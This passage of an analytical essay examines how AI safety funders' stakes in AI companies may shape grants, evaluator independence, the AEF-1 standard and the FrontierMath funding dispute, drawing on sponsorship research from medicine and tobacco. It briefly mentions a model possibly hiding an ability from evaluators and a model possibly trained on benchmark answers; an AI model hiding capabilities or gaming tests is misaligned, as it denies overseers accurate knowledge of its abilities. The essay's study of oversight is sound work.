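A funder with AI shares can also unintentionally leave its grantees short of money. Suppose it holds a fraction *s* of its assets in AI companies and gives away a fixed percentage of its assets each year. If AI shares fall by 80% and everything else keeps its value, the funder's assets and grants both fall by a fraction 0.8 × *s*.

Take a foundation with $16 billion, half of it in AI shares, that gives away 5% a year:

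1. Before the fall, it gives $800 million a year.
2. Its AI shares drop from $8 billion to $1.6 billion, leaving it with $9.6 billion in total.
3. At 5%, it now gives $480 million a year, a cut of 40%.

The cut would be larger if the rest of the money were also in technology shares, because a crash in AI would probably lower their value too. The last column of this table is based on a 30% fall in those shares.

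| AI shares as a proportion of assets | Cut in grants if only AI shares fall | Cut if other assets fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 35% |
| 25% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 40% | 55% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

A funder with only a tenth of its money in AI companies could therefore have to cut its grants by a third. This may matter for Moskovitz, whose fortune began with Facebook.

If Millrace's donor cut all his grants by 40%, Millrace would lose $960,000 of its $3 million budget. He might instead protect groups he already supports and turn away new ones, so new founders with good ideas might suffer more than Millrace. If Coefficient cut its AI grants by 40% and nobody else did, the total that Manifund expects for 2026 would fall by about 22%. But other funders also own AI shares, so they might have to cut back at the same time.

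Foundations don't have to give away a fixed percentage of their assets. The one in the example could keep giving $800 million a year by paying out 8.3% of its reduced assets, which would last 12 years even with no investment returns. If the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake lost 80% of its value, the remaining $26 billion would cover a $250 million annual budget for a century, although the foundation would have to sell some shares to get the cash. Very rich funders might therefore choose to cut their giving after a crash, as the formula predicts, but the crash would be unlikely to force them to.

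The rise in the shares' value also explains some of the pressure to give more now. A private foundation must give away 5% of its assets each year. If Bass's figures are right and such a foundation holds the shares, the rise from $500 million to $7.7 billion would increase that minimum from $25 million to $385 million. The increase of $360 million is close to the $409 million that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

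Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, has asked grantmakers about "p(crash)", the probability that AI valuations collapse. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance of the crash in the example. Its expected grants fall by only 8%, but its grantees will lose either nothing or 40%. A group that has hired staff expecting steady funding would need reserves to survive a 40% cut.

### What happened when FTX failed

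One of the field's largest funders has already collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, FTX, started the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on AI safety and other long-term risks. In November, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned together and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

The people running the bankruptcy then tried to recover some of the money FTX had given away. American law lets them reclaim certain payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, if the company received nothing of similar value in return. Donations usually meet that last condition, so an organisation can have to repay a grant it has already spent on salaries. Lightcone settled such a claim with money that Tallinn advanced.

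FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the stake sold for $884 million in 2024, with the proceeds going to FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025). FTX's grantmaking fund failed because the company's main business was a fraud, so the profitable AI investment did not help the fund's grantees.

A fall in Anthropic's shares would probably only shrink future grants, because a foundation that had honestly given away cash would have no reason to ask for it back. But AI wealth is riskier than FTX's in one respect, because a fall in its value could hurt many funders at once. In 2022, groups that lost Future Fund money could turn to Moskovitz and Tallinn, but a crash in AI shares might hit both of them. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having several funders helps much less,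 though, if they all own the same shares.

### Family and career ties

Some links between funders and AI companies do not involve shares. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, with Moskovitz and Tuna, and served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, and joined Anthropic himself in early 2025. He was still helping to lead Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, when Anthropic started in 2021, so for a time he had a close family interest in a company its grantees studied.

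Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated how dangerous advanced AI might be and how soon it might arrive. That research helped Open Philanthropy decide which causes to fund. He announced the move in a public post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), and noted that he had first shown it to both organisations' communications staff.

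Moves like this can affect people who stay where they are. A grantmaker who might want a job at Anthropic in two years has a reason not to make enemies there, even if she owns no shares and never applies. But these moves also follow naturally from shared interests. Someone who has studied AI risk for seven years will often find that the people working most directly on it are at AI companies. And a company that hired nobody from the safety field would worry many of the people who criticise these moves.

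One useful safeguard was that Carlsmith's team aimed to write up its reasoning so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff could still follow it and say where it went wrong. Readers can check an argument about when powerful AI will arrive without knowing who its author is married to or where he will work next. A decision to fund one group and reject another is much harder to check, because funders seldom publish their reasons for rejections.

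### Would these funders go easy on AI companies?

Bass argues that the third-party evaluator METR and other safety groups cannot afford to harm Anthropic, because its shares pay for their work. This overstates each group's own incentive to protect Anthropic. Suppose Millrace's donor is the foundation with $16 billion, half of it in Anthropic, and that Millrace publishes a finding that lowers Anthropic's share price by 5%. The foundation loses $400 million, or 2.5% of its assets. If it cuts every grant by 2.5%, Millrace loses $60,000 of its $2.4 million. That is a small loss in return for publishing its most important paper yet, and other grantees would bear nearly all of the cuts.

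The donor's reaction is a much bigger threat. If he is angry about losing $400 million and doesn't renew the grant, Millrace loses the whole $2.4 million. So the argument that funders will go easy on AI companies depends mostly on whether those funders would punish a grantee, or quietly avoid funding one that might cause trouble.

Defenders reply that the shares belong to charity, so nobody gets richer by protecting Anthropic. Moving the shares to a nonprofit is an improvement because it removes Moskovitz and Tuna's personal profit, but they still have an interest in how much they can give away. A donor who thinks that each $5,000 could save a child's life might care about losing $400 million of future grants at least as much as about losing $400 million of their own money. The couple have also refused to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who decides when to sell. Coefficient's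 policy of giving away its shares in the safety companies it funds does not cover the couple's older stake in Anthropic.

The funders' grants to critics are better evidence. Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. He also told The New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. He has offered at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections of AI companies' security before they release new models. Most of these measures would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares if governments adopted them. People who mainly wanted to protect an investment would be unlikely to spend their money this way.

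These examples are weaker evidence of how the funders treat Anthropic compared with its rivals. A speed limit would slow every company, and the leading ones might welcome it if it prevented others from catching up. A funder could support strict rules for the whole industry and still hesitate to fund a project that investigated only Anthropic. There could also be a bias against Anthropic's rivals. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents, and a damaging report about OpenAI could help Anthropic. OpenAI brought Redwood in anyway, so it apparently did not think the connection disqualified Redwood.

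Bass also argues that warnings about AI help Anthropic by creating hype and demand for regulation that would favour it. If that were true, grants to alarmed critics would be further evidence of bias. But a reassuring report would also help Anthropic by calming its customers, while a frightening one would advertise how powerful its models are, so looking at what safety groups publish can't test this theory.

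The defence that separate staff make the decisions applies better to Coefficient than to SFF. Coefficient's own staff investigate and approve grants, and most of them have presumably never discussed Anthropic's share price with Moskovitz. But they know who provides the money, and some may hope to work at Anthropic. At SFF, Tallinn himself decides how much to trust each evaluator and can adjust the results, so his record of supporting restrictions on AI is more reassuring than SFF's procedure.

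The newest funders have no such record. The OpenAI Foundation has not published its AI safety grants, and Anthropic's fund has not announced any. Both also have closer ties to a company than Moskovitz or Tallinn does, since the foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and the fund belongs to Anthropic. A large, unrestricted grant to a group that had recently embarrassed the company would be good evidence that the funder can tolerate criticism. Until these funders publish grants like that, applicants have reason to assume that criticism could cost them money.

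## Can an evaluator be independent of the companies it tests?

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still need their help. Before a model is released, only the company can provide access to it. The company also controls its internal records and decides what the evaluator may publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. Refusing company money is therefore not enough to meet this definition.

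### What an evaluator needs from a company

Suppose a company lets Millrace send questions to an unreleased model and read the answers, but not examine its internals. Millrace could miss signs that the model is hiding an ability. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that treats this kind of access as the minimum and access to the internals as the ideal. It also calls for enough computing power and time, and for freedom to choose methods and present results, according to Adan and colleagues.

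A study of twelve African evaluation projects found that groups which designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Government AI safety institutes divided the work in a similar way in a 2025 international exercise on AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the testing. The published reports do not show Kenya running any models. These findings come from documents and partly reflect how the researchers defined independence, but an evaluator that cannot rerun a test still has trouble checking a surprising result.

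Free computing can create dependence, as donations can. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI developers might lose control of their models, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. But it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. If Millrace used $400,000 of free tokens a year and the company withdrew them after a harsh finding, Millrace would have to add about 13% to its $3 million budget to replace them. Adan and colleagues count such credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can take them back. They count charitable grants as fully under its control while the money lasts, which leaves out the pressure of needing a renewal.

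A company may also limit what the evaluator can publish. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material.

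METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). An outside expert who wanted to argue for a number in that range would lack much of the evidence METR had seen. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but a company could also use it to hide something embarrassing, and readers would have to rely on METR to object.

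METR had fewer problems of this kind in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Deeper access may lead to more redactions because evaluators see more secrets, but the two studies also addressed different questions.

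An evaluator also usually wants the company to invite it back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR employees workspace and company equipment, while keeping the power to require some redactions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff and partly because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

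METR has risked offending Anthropic at least once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR access for the 11-week study three months later. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and refusing access to a well-known critic might have made it look bad. A company under less scrutiny might refuse.

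A contract can help protect an evaluator's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends clear access rights, so that a company cannot restrict a review halfway through or stop evaluators from following up a worrying finding. It also lists terms for revoking access as a possible security measure. Those terms could undo the protection if the company alone decides what counts as a security problem.

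Evaluators and companies also hire from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote on the EA Forum that METR has to compete with frontier AI companies for the people it needs. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. METR could hire people with no such ties, but they might be less able to spot a flaw in a company's safety argument.

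Finally, companies often choose who examines them. For an unreleased model, a company can usually pick the evaluator it finds easiest to work with, even if every evaluator on its list is honest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because anyone can test a released model.

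### How five evaluators pay for their work

The table compares five organisations that test models or rate AI companies' safety practices. Some of the information about Redwood and SaferAI comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter whose claims need checking. For example, it describes $37.8 billion as roughly seven times $336 million, when the actual ratio is more than 100.

| Evaluator | Main sources of money | Link to AI companies |
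|---|---|---|
| METR | Foundations, pooled funds and individuals; a small European AI Office contract | Free tokens; grants recommended by SFF, whose donors include an early Anthropic investor |
| Transluce | 38% from AI company staff in 2025; its policy does not break down the rest | Those donors worked at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Donations at first; now a company that also sells products | Frontier AI companies are possible customers |
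| Redwood Research | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Coefficient's main donors put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit |
| SaferAI | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round |

METR has the strictest published rule. It refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This could cost METR a lot of money, now that Anthropic's staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars to charity. The rule doesn't cover outside shareholders such as Tallinn, so METR can accept the SFF grants he funds. METR's other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Having so many donors should make METR less dependent on any one of them, but its donor list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much METR relies on each.

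Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems and investigates their behaviour, accepts money that METR would refuse. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives these figures for 2025:

- 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees.
- 6% came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees.
- None came from AI companies themselves.

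The employees' donations were all unrestricted, so the donors could not reserve the money for particular projects, but they could still decide not to give again. The risk depends on how many donors there were, which is not stated in the policy. Annoying one of 50 Anthropic employees would put less of Transluce's funding at risk than annoying a single employee who had given nearly all of the 32%.

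Transluce's policy forbids funders from having editorial control or ruling out areas of research. It allows AI companies to pay for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, although Transluce had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. It also bars staff from evaluating a company if they work for it, or if they, their spouse or their dependants have a significant financial interest in it. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have given it money.

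Transluce counts donors as AI company staff only if they worked at an AI company when they gave, which leaves out former employees who still hold shares. Someone who left Anthropic in March with $20 million of its shares and gave Transluce $1 million in April would not count. This gap may matter more once Anthropic's employees can freely sell or give away their shares. Outside investors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn do not count either. Transluce defines companies more broadly, and treats a grant from the OpenAI Foundation as money from an AI developer.

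The $36 million that Stan reports for Redwood's grant is probably about one year's share of the $70 million or more that Coefficient has announced, but it could be a separate grant.

Either figure is very large for Redwood. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, so $36 million would cover more than 12 years at that rate. The newsletter also reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and presents this as a sign of fragility. But American charities usually record an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it, so a year of low revenue can naturally follow a year of high revenue. Redwood still had $6.5 million of assets, enough for more than two years at its 2024 rate of spending. Its dependence will become more serious if it hires enough people to spend $36 million a year, because Longview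 was the only funder apart from Coefficient that gave that much to the whole field in 2025, according to Manifund's list.

Stan reports that Redwood was one of two groups OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face breach. METR also lists its own investigation of the incident. Because Redwood gets most of its money from Coefficient, it could displease OpenAI without losing its main source of funding. But OpenAI still chose which groups to bring in and presumably decided which internal records they could see, so Redwood depended on the company's cooperation.

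SaferAI scores twelve AI companies on their safety practices. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and advises on the scoring method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict of interest policy. Advice from someone inside a company could make the scores more accurate, but it could also steer the method towards things Anthropic already does well. SaferAI could reduce this concern by publishing the advice and asking people at rival companies for advice too.

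### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators largely wrote the standard for judging their own independence, AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* states that Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the standard in December 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) states that METR staff contributed to it. Evaluators know from experience how companies can obstruct an evaluation, but they also have an interest in rules that their own organisations can meet.

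These are the main clauses on money, jobs and ownership:

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | The company whose system is being tested has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict of interest policy |
| 2.4 | The evaluator discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |
| 2.4(3) | The disclosure covers shares in the evaluator held by a competitor of the tested company |
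| 2.4(5) | The disclosure covers evaluation staff who also work for the tested company or a direct competitor |

Only clause 2.2 rules out a relationship, while the other clauses rely on policies and disclosure. AEF-1 also seems to let companies pay for evaluations, because Transluce designed its policy to comply with clause 2.3 and that policy permits paid work. Suppose an AI company paid Millrace a fixed $300,000 to test a model, a tenth of Millrace's budget. Millrace could reasonably say that the company did not control its finances. That claim would be much harder to defend if the company paid $2.4 million.

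The AI Evaluator Forum later proposed stricter rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on what they find. A fixed fee for the evaluation seems acceptable, but a large contract for Apollo's monitoring software could disqualify Apollo from evaluating the company that bought it.

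The letter would allow redactions only temporarily and only for reasons such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions in METR's study would probably qualify. An evaluation could therefore meet this condition even if readers couldn't check much of the evidence, at least until the company released it.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

On 28 November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the industry for the public to trust them. He mapped their links to AI companies, wealthy donors and charities, citing the example of Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight and has worked for both OpenAI and Longview. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics had already attacked some evaluators for their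 ties to effective altruism.

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine oil companies' investors funding charities that then set up independent pollution inspectors. The comparison explains why people might be suspicious, but a map of links cannot show how strong each link is. A former job at OpenAI, a current grant from Tallinn and a small donation from an Anthropic engineer could all appear as lines on the map, although they create very different conflicts of interest.

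People involved with AEF-1 responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to the standard. On 3 December, he replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) that the standard was full of loopholes. He also complained that its 19 pages leave out the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and that about a third of its 39 references are self-citations.

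**Recent jobs and job offers.** The question in clause 2.4(5) is whether staff "simultaneously work" for the tested company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman is right about this gap, and other fields have closed it. The scientific journal PNAS, for instance, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

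He gives three examples. A METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the 2026 assessment. Another METR researcher had worked at OpenAI before contributing to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had earlier advised OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the model's system card, OpenAI's own account of how it tested the model.

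Clause 2.4's broader requirement to disclose relevant conflicts could cover all three cases, but the evaluator decides which conflicts are relevant. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures section, so METR apparently disclosed more than the checklist required. An evaluator that wanted to hide such talks could still complete the checklist truthfully.

Clause 2.2 covers only the company whose system is being tested. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that tests its competitor Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's shares. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still owns the stake it bought in Goodfire in 2025, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work.

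The announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and OpenAI presumably accepted the connection. The September letter is stricter and says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. But it doesn't explain whether a small shareholding, such as Anthropic's in Goodfire, counts as ownership. American heart associations have a clearer rule for the experts who write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the related recommendations.

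Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. He describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The company later offers him a job while he is evaluating it, and he writes a favourable report. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this. Listing every friendship would be impractical in such a small field, but one more line on the checklist could ask about siblings, parents and housemates.

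**Future access.** Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with companies using future access to influence a current evaluation. As Adan and colleagues point out, the standard is designed to cover one evaluation at a time. A company could give Millrace everything it asked for in March, read its harsh report in April and choose another evaluator in June, and the March evaluation would still have met the standard.

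The September letter partly answers this objection. It asks companies to protect embedded evaluators from retaliation and names lawsuits and loss of funding as dangers, but it doesn't require a company to invite a critic back. A three-year contract would help more than one for a single model, provided the company could not end it over an unwelcome finding.

His remaining objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Clause 2.4 could cover a donor's shares if the evaluator considered them relevant, but a specific question about them would be more reliable. Evaluators may not know what their donors own, particularly when the money arrives through a pooled fund, but they could at least ask anyone who supplies a large part of their budget. If a donor refused to answer, the evaluator could disclose the refusal.

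### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

A conflict of interest can arise before an evaluation begins if a company pays for the test to be created. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems for measuring AI progress, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support at about the same time.

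Some of the mathematicians who had written problems were surprised to learn that OpenAI had paid for them. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, so it could have trained a model on the answers. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders had no way to verify this.

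Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. If a model did much better on the other 250, people would have reason to suspect that it had seen the answers. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score shows why readers need a result from someone other than the company selling the model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. The company had used more computing power in its own test, and both the model and the set of problems had changed since then.

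Epoch's disclosure of OpenAI's funding let mathematicians decide whether to work on the project, and the held-back solutions gave Epoch a way to detect unfair training. Neither change removed OpenAI's influence as the customer, because a company that commissions a test can still choose a subject in which it expects its models to improve.

### When evaluators criticise companies their donors own

Some evaluators have published findings that were bad for companies linked to their donors. METR receives grants through SFF, whose two main donors invested in Anthropic. After its critical review in May, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, the month Anthropic listed its shares. The November review found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

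*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI, whose main funder is Tallinn, has lowered Anthropic's safety score three times, including once from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, and eventually to the equivalent of 1.7.

These cases count against the strongest version of the critics' argument, including Bass's claim that METR cannot afford to harm Anthropic. But METR also agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and that conclusion probably mattered more to investors than the disagreement over a threshold. SaferAI still ranked Anthropic first among the companies it scored, and a donor with Anthropic shares might not mind a low score if every rival scored lower.

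Readers also can't tell from published criticism what an evaluator left out. When Millrace's director moved her finding from the title to the fourth page, the paper still contained bad news about her donor's company, so it could have been counted as an example of independence. Better evidence would come from comparing the summaries of several evaluators who have different funders and test the same model with the same access.

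## Does funding change which research gets done?

A match between a donor's interests and the topics grantees study doesn't prove that the money influenced their research. If a donor who worries about deceptive AI funds twenty research groups and all twenty study deception, he may have picked groups that wanted to study it anyway, as Millrace's first grantmaker did. Something else may also have influenced both the donor and the researchers. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, both had good reason to take more interest in language models, so grants and papers on the subject would probably have grown together even if neither had affected the other.

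Funders can shift what a field studies by choosing which researchers to support, even if no researcher changes her mind. Their influence goes further when researchers take up or drop topics to suit a funder.

The best way to tell whether funding changes what researchers study is to compare those who won a grant with similar researchers who narrowly missed it. If only the grant winners drift towards the funder's interests, the money probably caused the change. A funder that suddenly leaves for reasons unrelated to the research provides a similar test, and its internal documents may show what it wanted. Asking researchers is less reliable because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out, they may overlook outside influences on their own choices.

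### Company money in medicine and nutrition

Most of the evidence on funding and findings concerns companies that pay for studies of their own drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

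Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and about 67 would reach favourable conclusions. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

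The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so careless methods don't explain the difference. The choice of question may explain more. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be accurate and still leave out the comparison that would hurt the sponsor. Companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

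These results apply best to an AI company that pays for tests of its own model, because it could choose tests it expects to pass. They apply less well to philanthropists, who have no product being tested. A donor with a large holding of Anthropic shares is somewhere in between, and a donor who fears AI might prefer findings that it is dangerous. AI safety research also rarely has an outcome as clear as whether a patient recovered. But readers could still check whether the conclusions of any published AI safety paper match its results, whichever findings its funder would prefer.

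A review of the literature up to September 2017 found 36 studies of whether and how funders influence research agendas. Nineteen compared topics by funder and found that companies tended to favour work on things they could sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, and found that researchers were generally aware that sponsors could affect their priorities.

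*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the food industry-sponsored projects Fabbri and colleagues looked at dealt with lack of exercise and only 10% with highly processed food. However, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded nutrition studies and others. Few of the studies in that sample disclosed food industry money, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

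Tobacco is the clearest case, because lawsuits forced the companies to release their documents. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the grants, and the council refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive. The council could therefore steer research by choosing what to fund, without asking any scientist to change a result.

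The tobacco case shows that a funder with enough money and a bad motive can distort a body of research by choosing which honest researchers to support. AI safety donors have nothing like cigarette sales to protect, and several of them publish lists of the topics they want to fund. But a funder with good motives and a mistaken view of the risks could distort research in the same way.

### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

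Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, measured influence more directly in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). He studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money for narrow topics. A typical competition offered $2–3 million for a subject such as brain tumours in children (Myers, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, 2019). Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. This comparison is close to ideal because both groups had wanted the money enough to apply.

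Applicants who won grants published more than those who didn't, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years, and most of the winners apparently went back to their earlier interests once the money ran out.

Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much money it would take to change their research. Scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million to shift their research by 30%, a common amount in his data. How well a competition fitted their earlier work mattered much more than how much it offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. A funder who wants more research on a topic will therefore usually do better to find people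 who already want to do it.

The $4 million figure is probably too high for AI safety. A mid-career biologist has equipment and staff suited to one kind of experiment, and can usually ask NIH to fund a topic of her own choice. A young programmer might move from one area of AI safety to another after a few months of reading, and an average BlueDot grant, about $7,200, could pay for some of that time. Many AI safety groups also have only one or two large funders they can ask. Funders may therefore have more influence for less money in AI safety than in Myers's data, but measuring this would require records of rejected applicants, which AI safety funders seldom release.

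*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examined what happens when funders give scientists more freedom. It compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, with prize-winning biologists who relied on NIH grants. The 2009 version included 73 HHMI scientists and 393 prize winners, according to MIT News. HHMI appoints people for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction. NIH grants typically last three to five years and pay for a specified project.

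The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. Their topics changed more after the appointment. This pattern suggests that they took more risks, and not just that HHMI had picked rising stars. The researchers adjusted for differences in the scientists' earlier careers, but HHMI's extra money and prestige could still explain some of the gap.

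A scientist under the stricter system might have to risk losing funding to pursue a project that reviewers reject, as the geneticist Mario Capecchi did. In 1980 NIH reviewers liked two of his three proposed projects but strongly recommended that he drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all of the grant on the third anyway. It worked, NIH renewed his funding in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the research in 2007. He said that if the project had failed, his funding would have ended abruptly.

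This study applies to AI safety better than the studies of companies do, because HHMI is a philanthropic funder without a product to sell. But HHMI chose scientists who already had strong records, so the results don't show that any new group would do well with ten years of freedom. A long grant with few conditions also makes the initial choice of researchers more important, because that choice becomes the funder's main way to influence the research.

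### What studies of AI research have found

Abdalla and Abdalla counted how many computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from 14 large technology companies. The last column leaves out professors whose funding they couldn't determine.

| Professors | Direct company funding | None listed | Unknown | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
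| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Counting past jobs and support during training as well raised the share to 84% of all professors with known funding, and to 97% of those who had written about AI ethics. The paper argues that such widespread ties let companies influence which questions academics ask.

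The table supports only part of that argument. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have received direct company funding than AI professors in general, so these figures are no evidence that companies singled out their critics. The study also didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove the companies intended to influence anyone, and that the four elite universities they studied may not represent others.

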